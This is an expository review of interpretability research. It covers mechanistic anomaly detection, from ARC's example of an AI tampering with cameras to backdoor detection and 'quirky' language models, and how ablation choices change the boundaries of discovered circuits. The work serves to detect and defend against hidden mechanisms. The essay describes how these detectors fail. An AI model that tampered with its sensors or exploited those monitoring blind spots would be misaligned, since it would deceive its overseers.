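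The plan is meant for cases where the output alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Christiano's example, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is an AI system that predicts what cameras will show if it takes some action. On trusted cases, it predicts smiling faces because it predicts happy people. In another case, it might predict them because the action would tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same, so only a difference in how the system arrived at it could reveal the tampering.

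This gets around the definitional circle. "M operates here" now means that the explanation from the trusted cases accounts for the new output, and that can be true or false whether or not the output is good. The epistemic problem remains if two mechanisms can differ without anyone being able to tell them apart, and Christiano takes this possibility seriously. His closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers:

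1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Compute the remainder when *a*^*n* is divided by *n*.
3. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes.

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of those factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. 563 passes because it is prime. Intuitively these are different reasons, but the test performs the same steps on both numbers and never computes their factors, so there is no equivalent of Q that an observer could detect switching on.

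Better tests do separate the two kinds of number, so this is not a proven case of indistinguishable mechanisms, and Christiano says he has none. He worries that someone could have the Fermat test but no way to derive a better one from it, as was true of mathematicians until the 1970s. He guessed there was about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He argues that if mechanisms can't be distinguished efficiently, interpretability won't help either, because researchers would have no workable procedure to discover.

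Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turn the idea into a practical test. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and record how well each copy does on a set of trusted inputs. They have no right answer for a new input, so they record how well each copy reproduces the original model's output. If the new input relies on the same weights as the trusted ones, the two sets of scores should rise and fall together across the copies. A weak correlation suggests that the model is doing something different on the new input.

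The doubling network shows why this can work. Scores on trusted numbers below 1,000 depend on P's weight, so the procedure, which favors changes that keep those scores good, changes that weight very little. Q is idle on those numbers, so its weights can change almost freely. At 1,500 the output also depends on Q, so much of the variation there comes from changes that don't affect the trusted scores. The correlation is therefore weak, and the method flags 1,500 without the developer needing to know that the correct answer is 3,000.

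Most of the evidence comes from backdoors, behaviors that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. Q is effectively a backdoor whose trigger is any number above 1,000. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, Keenan and colleagues report an average defense-effectiveness score of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. Their evidence on naturally unusual inputs is more preliminary. Their theory also assumes that the anomalous mechanism uses weights that can change without affecting normal behavior. That is reasonable for a hidden backdoor, which has to leave normal performance intact, but less so for an ordinary mistake, which may come from the usual weights working as they normally do on an input where that gives the wrong answer.

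A flag doesn't mean that the output is bad, either. Suppose P could not output more than 2,000, and another part supplied the rest when the answer was larger. Given an input of 1,500, the network would correctly output 3,000, and the method would have the same reason to flag that output.

### Finding parts without naming a behavior

Another way to keep the behavior out of the definition is to divide the network into mechanisms before choosing any behavior to explain. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) do this by treating all the weights as one long list of numbers and splitting it into several lists, called components, that add up to the original. They look for components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The underlying principle, minimum description length, is that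 the best description of something is the shortest.

They tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these networks computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method recovered components that matched the individual functions, although some also computed part of a second function. It took a lot of computation and tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less computation because it splits each weight matrix into much simpler pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a further version to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text.

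A decomposition can give a short description of every run in the data and still not predict the output on a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition that has a separate component for every input in the data, each built to give the right output on that input alone. For the doubling network, one component would contain a weight of 2 used only on the number 7, and another would contain a weight of 2 used only on 8. This decomposition reproduces every output in the data with one component at a time, but it is a lookup table with no entry for 1,500, much like a definition of M that covers only tested inputs.

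To exclude such tables, they require that the output stay about the same whichever unneeded pieces someone removes or leaves in. A single component that doubles every input meets this requirement, but the table does not. If the component for 8 stays in while the network processes 7, the weights add up to 4 and the output is 28 instead of 14.

If the data include numbers on both sides of 1,000, this procedure should separate P from Q, since only P is needed for small numbers. The procedure doesn't require anyone to mention doubling, so it avoids the definitional circle. But which pieces count as needed still depends on the data. If the data stop at 1,000, Q is never needed. Q's weights must still be included, because the parts of the decomposition must add up to the whole network, but they could end up in what Bushnaq and colleagues call the delta component, which is the difference between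 the original weights and the sum of the pieces. The method defines this component as unimportant on every input, and a penalty keeps it small without guaranteeing that it is empty. A developer who looks up which pieces matter at 1,500 might therefore find only P. Removing the delta component and comparing outputs would still expose Q, for the same reason that ablating everything except P does.

The language model's decomposition has a related weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would most change the model's output, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of those pieces could matter a great deal together. The researchers would like more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a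 short description that leaves out circuits with very rare effects still predicts almost every case of interest. Leaving out those circuits is sensible for someone who wants to understand the model's typical behavior, but a developer worried about rare failures could miss the circuits that cause them.

### Watching the network on inputs without answers

The simplest approach is to run the new input and look at what happens inside the network. At 1,500, Q outputs 1, which it never did during testing. We can see this without knowing the right answer or first deciding whether Q belongs to M.

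It does require looking beyond M. Huang, Tao and colleagues built a predictor that checks for a known mechanism's key variables. If applied here, it would detect P working normally and predict success. To notice Q, an observer has to watch for anything unusual in the rest of the network, and in a large model something is unusual on almost every new input.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well this works. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on the models' normal activity, using easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. One common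 detector measured how far a model's activity was from its average on the easy questions, relative to how much that activity normally varies.

The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked for every model and task. The usual score is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on the tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to the name instead of the faulty rule.

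The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions you can't tell from the output which rule the model used. Johnston and colleagues report results for some detectors that had also seen the test questions without labels. In three of the four averages, these detectors scored higher on questions where the two rules agreed than on questions where they disagreed. This is encouraging for the developer because the detectors were evidently responding to something other than wrong answers.

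The doubling network also shows how a distance measure can mislead. During testing, P's output never exceeded 2,000. For the input 1,500 it is 3,000, so a detector that measures distance from normal activity would flag that input even if Q did not exist. The correlation method that Keenan and colleagues use should not have this problem, because changes to P's weight affect large and small numbers in proportion to their size, and correlation does not depend on scale.

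Watching activity therefore avoids the definitional circle and weakens the epistemic one, since the developer can find relevant differences without knowing the right output. But it doesn't show which differences are harmful, and it works on only one input at a time, after that input has arrived. This is enough for a monitor that holds back suspicious outputs, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to decide before the inputs arrive, like the government that has not yet distributed any nets.

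Working directly from the weights might eventually help with untested inputs. ARC's later research includes an algorithm that estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random samples. Its accuracy guarantee is an average over many possible settings of the weights, so it doesn't cover every individual network. An average output can also hide errors the developer needs to know about. Over the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000, Q makes half of the doubling network's answers wrong but raises its average output only from 2,001 to 2,001.5.

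## How ablation method, metric and threshold move a circuit's boundary

In the doubling network, the developer found M's boundary by ablating each part and keeping the one whose ablation changed the answers. Researchers find circuits in language models in much the same way, but they have tens of thousands of connections to test, so they usually write a program. It applies the same test to every connection, without giving preference to the heads a researcher already suspects. The researcher still has to choose how to ablate a connection, how to measure the result and how large a change counts, and these choices can change which parts fall inside the boundary.

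### Deleting connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It represents the network as a graph, with a connection wherever one component can read another's output. At their level of detail, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. The procedure is:

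1. The researcher writes prompts that produce the behavior, pairs each with a corrupted prompt, and chooses a metric for comparing outputs.
2. The researcher chooses the units, such as whole heads or single neurons, and a threshold, τ.
3. The program starts at the output and works back toward the input. It takes one connection at a time and replaces the activity it carries with the activity from the corrupted prompt.
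4. If this moves the output further from the full network's output by less than τ, the program deletes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores it.
5. Once the program has tested every connection, whatever remains is the circuit.

Let *G* be the full network, *H* what remains of it so far, and *D* the distance between their outputs, usually the KL divergence. The program deletes connection *e* when:

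*D*(*G*, *H* without *e*) − *D*(*G*, *H*) < τ

The order of testing also matters, because deletions are permanent. Suppose a behavior needs either one of two heads, but not both. The program deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. By default, ACDC tests the heads in a layer from the highest-numbered to the lowest, though the numbering is arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result.

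ACDC can work well. In the greater-than task, the model should complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Testing 32,000 connections on 100 prompts takes more than three million runs of the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating every effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if a connection's activity changed slightly:

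estimated effect = (corrupted activity − clean activity) × gradient

EAP's estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same between the clean value and the corrupted one. Suppose a connection carries the value *a* and the output is *a* or 3, whichever is smaller. If *a* is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, ablating the connection lowers the output from 3 to 0. But when *a* is 5, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and EAP's estimate of the connection's effect is also 0.

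A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Here the gradient is 0 for two fifths of the way from 5 to 0 and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.6. Multiplying that by the change of −5 gives the correct value, −3. With only a few points, the average is approximate.

These methods score each connection. To turn the scores into a circuit, the researcher has to choose how to combine a connection's scores across prompts, for example by taking the sum or the median, and how many connections to keep. The circuit also depends on which method produces the scores. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits from EAP-IG and another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23 on average.

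### What to put in place of the original activity

Researchers mainly use four replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the activity to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its activity on another prompt, usually the corrupted one. ACDC does this by default.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance on average.

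Another option is to add random noise to the input and use the activity that results.

If a component normally outputs values between 40 and 60, setting its output to 0 gives later components a value they never normally receive, and they may respond in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoids zeros because they make it hard to tell whether a connection mattered or the input was merely unfamiliar. Mean and resample ablation keep the activity closer to what the network usually produces. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods remove only the information that varies across the prompts and preserve whatever is constant.

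Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the fourth method. This method can differ from mean ablation when later computation isn't linear. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, and the network should output its square, 0 or 100. Replacing the component with its mean, 5, gives an output of 25 every time. The best constant is about 7.1, which gives 50, halfway between the two right answers. Li and Janson report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss (a measure of error) than earlier methods. For any fixed set of parts, the lower loss is partly guaranteed, because they choose the constant to minimize it.

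### One sum, three circuits

A small example shows how much the replacement value can matter. Suppose a network's output is A + B, and its two parts have these values:

- On the clean prompt, A is 5 and B is 3, so the output is 8.
- On average over many prompts, A is 4 and B is 0.
- On the corrupted prompt, A is 0 and B is 3.

The researcher ablates each part in turn and keeps it if the output changes by at least the threshold.

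| Ablation | Change from ablating A | Change from ablating B | Kept at threshold 2 | Kept at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 | A and B | A |
| Mean | 1 | 3 | B | Neither |
| Resample | 5 | 0 | A | A |

At a threshold of 2, mean ablation and resample ablation produce circuits with no components in common for the same network and clean prompt. A's value on the clean prompt is close to its average, so mean ablation barely changes it. B is usually inactive but is active on both prompts in this pair, so resample ablation doesn't change it. If we measure error by the squared difference from the original output, optimal ablation matches mean ablation here because the output is a simple sum.

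Raising the threshold to 4 removes B from the zero-ablation circuit. It also empties the mean-ablation circuit, because the threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. Ablating both parts together changes the output by 4, which would have met the threshold.

The average also depends on which text the researcher uses to compute it. B averages 0 only over a wide range of text. Over prompts resembling this pair, it might average close to 3, and mean ablation would then drop B from the circuit.

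Conmy and colleagues found a real example of this in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built to carry out known programs, so they knew the right circuits in advance. When ACDC replaced activity with zeros, it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0. When it used activity from corrupted prompts, it did poorly, possibly because some connections, like B, carried the same activity on the original and corrupted prompts.

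### Score difference or KL divergence

The choice of metric can also move the boundary. The component N from the earlier example raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so a program that uses the difference between them as its metric deletes N at any threshold. But ablating N changes the probabilities, and the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions is about 0.47. A program that uses KL divergence therefore keeps N at any threshold up to that value.

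KL divergence can be less sensitive than the logit difference. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 12 higher than the logit for "John", every other word has negligible probability, and one head supplies 2 of the 12. Ablating that head lowers the logit difference by 2, but the probability of "Mary" only falls from 99.9994 to 99.995 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.00003, so almost any KL threshold would exclude the head.

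The metrics also differ in how they treat heads that lower the right name's score. Ablating such a head raises the score difference, so a program that keeps only connections whose loss hurts performance will delete the head. KL divergence, in contrast, counts a change in either direction. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the hand-found indirect-object circuit less well with the score difference than with KL divergence, but that it did well on a Python documentation task with that task's own metric. So no single metric was best across their tasks for matching the hand-found circuits.

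### How much published circuits change

By 2024, researchers had published several circuits for small language models and tested them in various ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven such studies and found that no two used the same method. They describe a method by six choices:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the positions in the text at which to ablate
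- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They then retested published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, and found that seemingly minor variations often changed the faithfulness scores significantly.

Ablation methods also differ in whether they remove components or connections. Wang and colleagues specified their indirect-object circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Each head in the circuit therefore still sent its output to every later component, including along connections that the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in circuits that ACDC found for a simple copying task. Keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared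 with keeping only the selected connections.

Repairing a corrupted run can make a circuit look better than it is for the same reason. If a researcher restores the clean activity of the circuit's components, information about the clean prompt can spread through connections that aren't in the circuit. Researchers can prevent this by starting with a clean run and corrupting every connection outside the circuit.

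*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) compares the circuits that seven configurations of EAP and its variants found for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The reference was the median of the seven circuits, which had 28 connections and came from EAP-IG with mean ablation and each connection's scores summed. Replacing mean ablation with activity from corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 16 connections, whose overlap with the reference was 0.571. Also using the median of each connection's scores instead of the sum gave 10 connections and an overlap of 0.086.

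An overlap of 0.571 between circuits of 16 and 28 connections means that all 16 are among the 28, so changing the replacement value only removed connections. An overlap of 0.086 means that the circuits of 10 and 28 connections share only three, so the change in how the scores were combined accounts for most of the disagreement.

All three circuits disagreed with the full model's output on 19 or 20 percent of inputs, and five of the seven circuits, with between 10 and 23 connections, had the same error and the same KL divergence to two digits. The circuits could be equally good, or none of them may have contributed much to the output, which would then have come mainly from the replacement activity. The error for an empty circuit would distinguish these explanations, but Méloux and colleagues do not give it. Their circuits for indirect objects in the same model are harder to interpret, because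 they disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behavior is weak evidence about its mechanism.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, EAP-IG found the same 20 connections on the indirect-object task with mean ablation as with corrupted activity, and again with the median instead of the sum. These circuits disagreed with the full model on only 11 or 12 percent of inputs. Plain EAP produced a different circuit, with an overlap of 0.391. The choice of ablation can matter a great deal for one model and task and not at all for another, so researchers have to check each case.

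A circuit can also fail completely under an ablation other than the one used to find it. Senthil Kumar's method trains a small addition to a model's weights so that a behavior survives on fewer connections. During training, every deleted connection carries activity from a corrupted prompt. One of the tasks is to supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing among four. On this task, the final circuits for three of the models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 under the original ablation. Senthil Kumar then tried mean ablation on circuits of chosen sizes in the same models:

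| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Guessing would score 0.25, so the two failing circuits must have consistently produced wrong names. Senthil Kumar saw similar sensitivity in circuits from models with unchanged weights when those circuits left out a comparable share of connections, so the problem is not limited to models trained, like these, to adapt to one kind of replacement activity. The circuits that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the network. In the table, too, the surviving circuit keeps the largest share, although three cases are too few to establish a pattern. When a circuit keeps 2 percent of the connections, the other 98 percent carry replacement activity, so it is not surprising that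 the choice of replacement matters.

### Which differences more data would remove

Some of this variation is sampling error. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it would be about 5 percent of the average with 100 prompts and about 0.5 percent with 10,000. Connections well above or below the threshold would then stay on the same side from sample to sample, though a few very close to it might still switch.

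To see how much sampling error affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 datasets from their original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the circuit search on each. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the average overlap between the circuits was 0.67. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8. With freshly generated datasets, the average overlap was 0.88. Fresh samples should vary about as much as resampled ones, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the amount of data.

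A connection's effect can vary between prompts, and more data would not remove that variation. If the effect is 6 on a third of prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 2 and its median is 0. At a threshold of 2, a researcher who takes the average will keep the connection, and one who takes the median will drop it. The average measures how much the connection contributes overall, while the median measures its effect on a typical prompt, so a developer worried about rare failures has good reason to avoid the median.

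Gradient estimates introduce another kind of error. In the earlier example where the output could not exceed 3, EAP would report no effect however many prompts had *a* at 5. Averaging the gradient over more points or ablating the connection directly would correct this, but both take more computation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes a probable case of this error in a subject-verb agreement task. The EAP circuit overlapped heavily with the one from direct patching but performed poorly, probably because it lacked one crucial connection from the input to the first MLP block. Senthil Kumar compared EAP-IG's scores with the exact effects on a coarse graph of GPT-2 small, using 16 examples, and found a rank correlation of 0.545. That is far better than chance, but connections near a threshold could easily be wrongly included or excluded.

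Every number in the table for the A + B example is exact, so more data or computation would not reconcile the circuits. Ablating A changes the output by 1 if the replacement is 4 and by 5 if it is 0, and both are facts about the network.

An experiment usually mixes these kinds of variation. Méloux and colleagues say the instability they measured is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it, because some of it could come from limited data or approximation. Researchers can partly separate the causes by adding prompts until the circuit stops changing, then checking some of the estimated effects directly. Any remaining difference between mean and resample ablation is probably due to the replacement values.

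### Different ablations as different questions

Miller and colleagues conclude that changing the ablation changes what a circuit has to do to pass the test. This suggests a defense against the charge that circuits are arbitrary. Each replacement value goes with its own question about what would have happened:

- With zero ablation, the researcher asks what the output would be if the part contributed nothing.
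- With mean ablation, the question is what the output would be if the part behaved as it does on average, whatever the prompt.
- With resample ablation, it is what the output would be if the part had received the other prompt.

In the A + B network, "B alone" is a correct answer to the second question at a threshold of 2, and "A alone" is a correct answer to the third. The answers don't contradict each other because the questions are different. This is the realist reply from the philosophy of mechanisms again, with the replacement value added to the description of the phenomenon.

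The defense works, but it means that a developer who says mechanism M produced the tested behavior hasn't yet made a definite claim, because someone else could truthfully name a mechanism that shares no parts with M. The developer also has to say what the comparison is. Some comparisons are more worth making than others. If a part never outputs 0 in use, someone predicting the model's behavior may have little interest in what would happen if it did. The defense also doesn't supply a threshold. A developer can set one by deciding how large an error would be acceptable, but should apply it to the circuit as a whole, since the errors from many small deletions can add up.

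Li and Subramani repeat their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reach the same conclusions, which makes it less likely that the choice of ablation produced them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and require a circuit to remain faithful throughout a range of replacement values, although someone still has to choose the range.

The choice of boundary affects how well a circuit predicts the model's output on new inputs. Suppose a developer used mean ablation on the A + B network and decided that M is B alone. On a new input, B is still 3, so M appears to be operating normally, but A has fallen to 0 and the output is 3 instead of 8. A developer who used resample ablation and decided that M is A alone would miss the opposite case, in which A stays at 5 and B falls to 0. Each boundary leaves out a part that can change the output,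 so predictions fail when that part changes. Including both parts avoids these failures but requires checking more of the network on every new input.

The developer could therefore take replacement values from inputs like those expected after release. This works only as far as the developer can anticipate those inputs. In the doubling network, Q outputs 0 on every number the developer tested, so all four of its replacement values are also 0, and no choice of ablation would put Q inside the boundary.

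## Different circuits that do the same work

If the choice of ablation can change which parts count as the circuit, two researchers can study the same behavior in the same network and list different parts. This undermines the extrapolation argument only if different lists mean different mechanisms, and they may not, because a network can contain several sets of parts that are each enough to produce the behavior.

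### Every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate explanation instead of searching for one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with small multilayer perceptrons trained on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried both of the strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use:

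- Find a circuit that reproduces the behavior, then work out what algorithm it carries out.
- Start with a candidate algorithm, then use interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that carry it out.

Both strategies produced multiple explanations. In the XOR example, 85 circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations. Starting from two candidate algorithms instead gave 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and an example using images of handwritten digits had 3,209 circuits.

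Alternative explanations can differ in trivial ways. If a neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, we can call it "both", with activity meaning true, or "not both", with activity meaning false, and adjust the next step to match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it is also easy to get a new circuit by re-expressing a component's activity in different coordinates or adding a variable that has no effect on the output. But alternatives can also involve different steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first input without the second, or the second without the first".

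Networks can also produce the same behavior with mechanisms of different sizes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

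Méloux, Maniu and colleagues discuss whether having many explanations is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and help people intervene on it, so many explanations can be good at once. But if understanding a network requires finding the one true explanation, researchers need stricter criteria than they use now.

A developer who wants to predict a model's behavior can take the pragmatic view. It works well for XOR because all 85 circuits are right on all four possible inputs, so it doesn't matter which one the developer uses. But tests of a language model cover a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and two circuits that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others. The developer doesn't need a unique circuit, but the alternatives have to make the same predictions about the inputs that matter.

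### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for different circuits that do the same work in pretrained language models. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. Since the words are random, their meaning doesn't help predict it.

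They sorted words into bands by how often each occurs in the models' training data. The main experiment used four bands, plus a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They tested five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. For each model and condition, they ran the ACDC search on three fresh sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

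In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Most of the variation appeared even within a band, so the low overlap between bands does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Word frequency did affect which connections ACDC kept, since the gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in all five models, but that gap was never larger than 0.032.

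### Keeping whole components or single connections

To find out whether these circuits do the same work, researchers have to run them with everything else ablated. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection, so connections outside the circuit can help produce the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the 85-point gap between the two methods in the largest model. When they tested the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, the model got about 12 percent of answers right with edge-level evaluation and about 97 percent with source-level evaluation.

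Source-level evaluation also treats two circuits as identical if they differ only in which of a head's outgoing connections they include. Edge-level evaluation can show whether the different sets of connections do the same job.

### Testing each circuit on the other inputs

In a cross-condition transfer test, researchers use one kind of input to find a circuit, then measure the circuit's performance on another kind. If a model has a special mechanism for rare words, the connections found only in the rare-word circuits should help mainly with rare words.

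Connections found in only one band's circuit helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five bands' circuits and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the original band. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

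Whole circuits sometimes transferred less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 percent on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. The full model scored at least 92.9 percent on every band, so a developer who used the common-word circuits to predict its performance on rare words would have underestimated it. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. When they repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Connections specific to one band still transferred well on that task.

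They also ran interchange interventions, copying the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, and swaps within a band worked almost equally well. This is only limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swaps worked best fairly late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the stream probably contains the answer already, so copying it would switch the output even if the two bands used different mechanisms to compute their answers.

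A transfer test is useful only if it can detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, each signaled by a cue at the start of the prompt. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. Circuits for different rules in these models overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore distinguish mechanisms that are this separate, but mechanisms in a pretrained model may share more parts.

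The experiment could also have missed small differences. Depending on the model, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. The added connections did help their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues think resample ablation caused this, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activity with zeros. But under zero ablation the added connections hardly helped on any band in the three largest models, so there was little benefit to compare across bands.

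ACDC could also have missed finer differences, because it made one decision about each connection for all positions in the text and treated each head as a single unit. The circuits could still look the same if the models used a head at different positions for rare and common words, or used different features inside it. The processing did differ somewhat, since the models settled on their answer in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

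### Circuits that fail on different inputs

Two circuits can have the same accuracy but get different answers wrong. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that this is common. He searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of settings from published implementations. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples.

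Mahale used Cohen's kappa to measure how much of this agreement was more than coincidence. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.015 here, and he concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. Many of them were poor candidates for the mechanism because they barely worked, with average accuracy as low as 51 percent at some sizes. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were about 95 percent accurate. His study covers only one model and one task.

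The copying circuits may have the same problem. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed about 78 to 93 percent of examples. That seems high, but the circuits' average accuracy was between 88 and 96 percent. If two circuits are each right 88 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on:

0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79 percent of examples

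At 96 percent accuracy, unrelated errors would produce 92 percent agreement, which is roughly the agreement reported. The circuits make these errors when the rest of the model is ablated, and the full model often gets the same examples right. Still, circuits that agree on average may not help a developer predict which inputs will cause problems.

### Circuits found by avoiding earlier ones

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with little in common. After finding one, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. In GPT-2, this produced two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each scored 100 percent with everything else set to zero, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined.

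Twenty circuits found this way shared only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of them. Without the penalty, the circuits shared 20 of 6,560. A connection had to appear in all twenty circuits to count as shared here, while the core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found had to appear in only three of five conditions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their tests don't establish this, because they ran each circuit with the rest of the model silenced. When they removed only the first circuit, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but it scored only 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit interfere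 with it. The second circuit can do the task by itself, but it may not do the task in the intact model. That isn't enough for the second premise of the extrapolation argument, which is about what actually produced the behavior.

### Why so many circuits work

Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why many different circuits can do the same work. A network's output is roughly a sum of many contributions, and the network gives the right answer if that answer's score is highest by any margin. Suppose six connections contribute 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 to the right name's score, and the network outputs that name whenever the total is at least 5. Then 3 + 2 is enough, and so is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, although the two sets share no connections. With tens of thousands of connections, the number of possible combinations is enormous.

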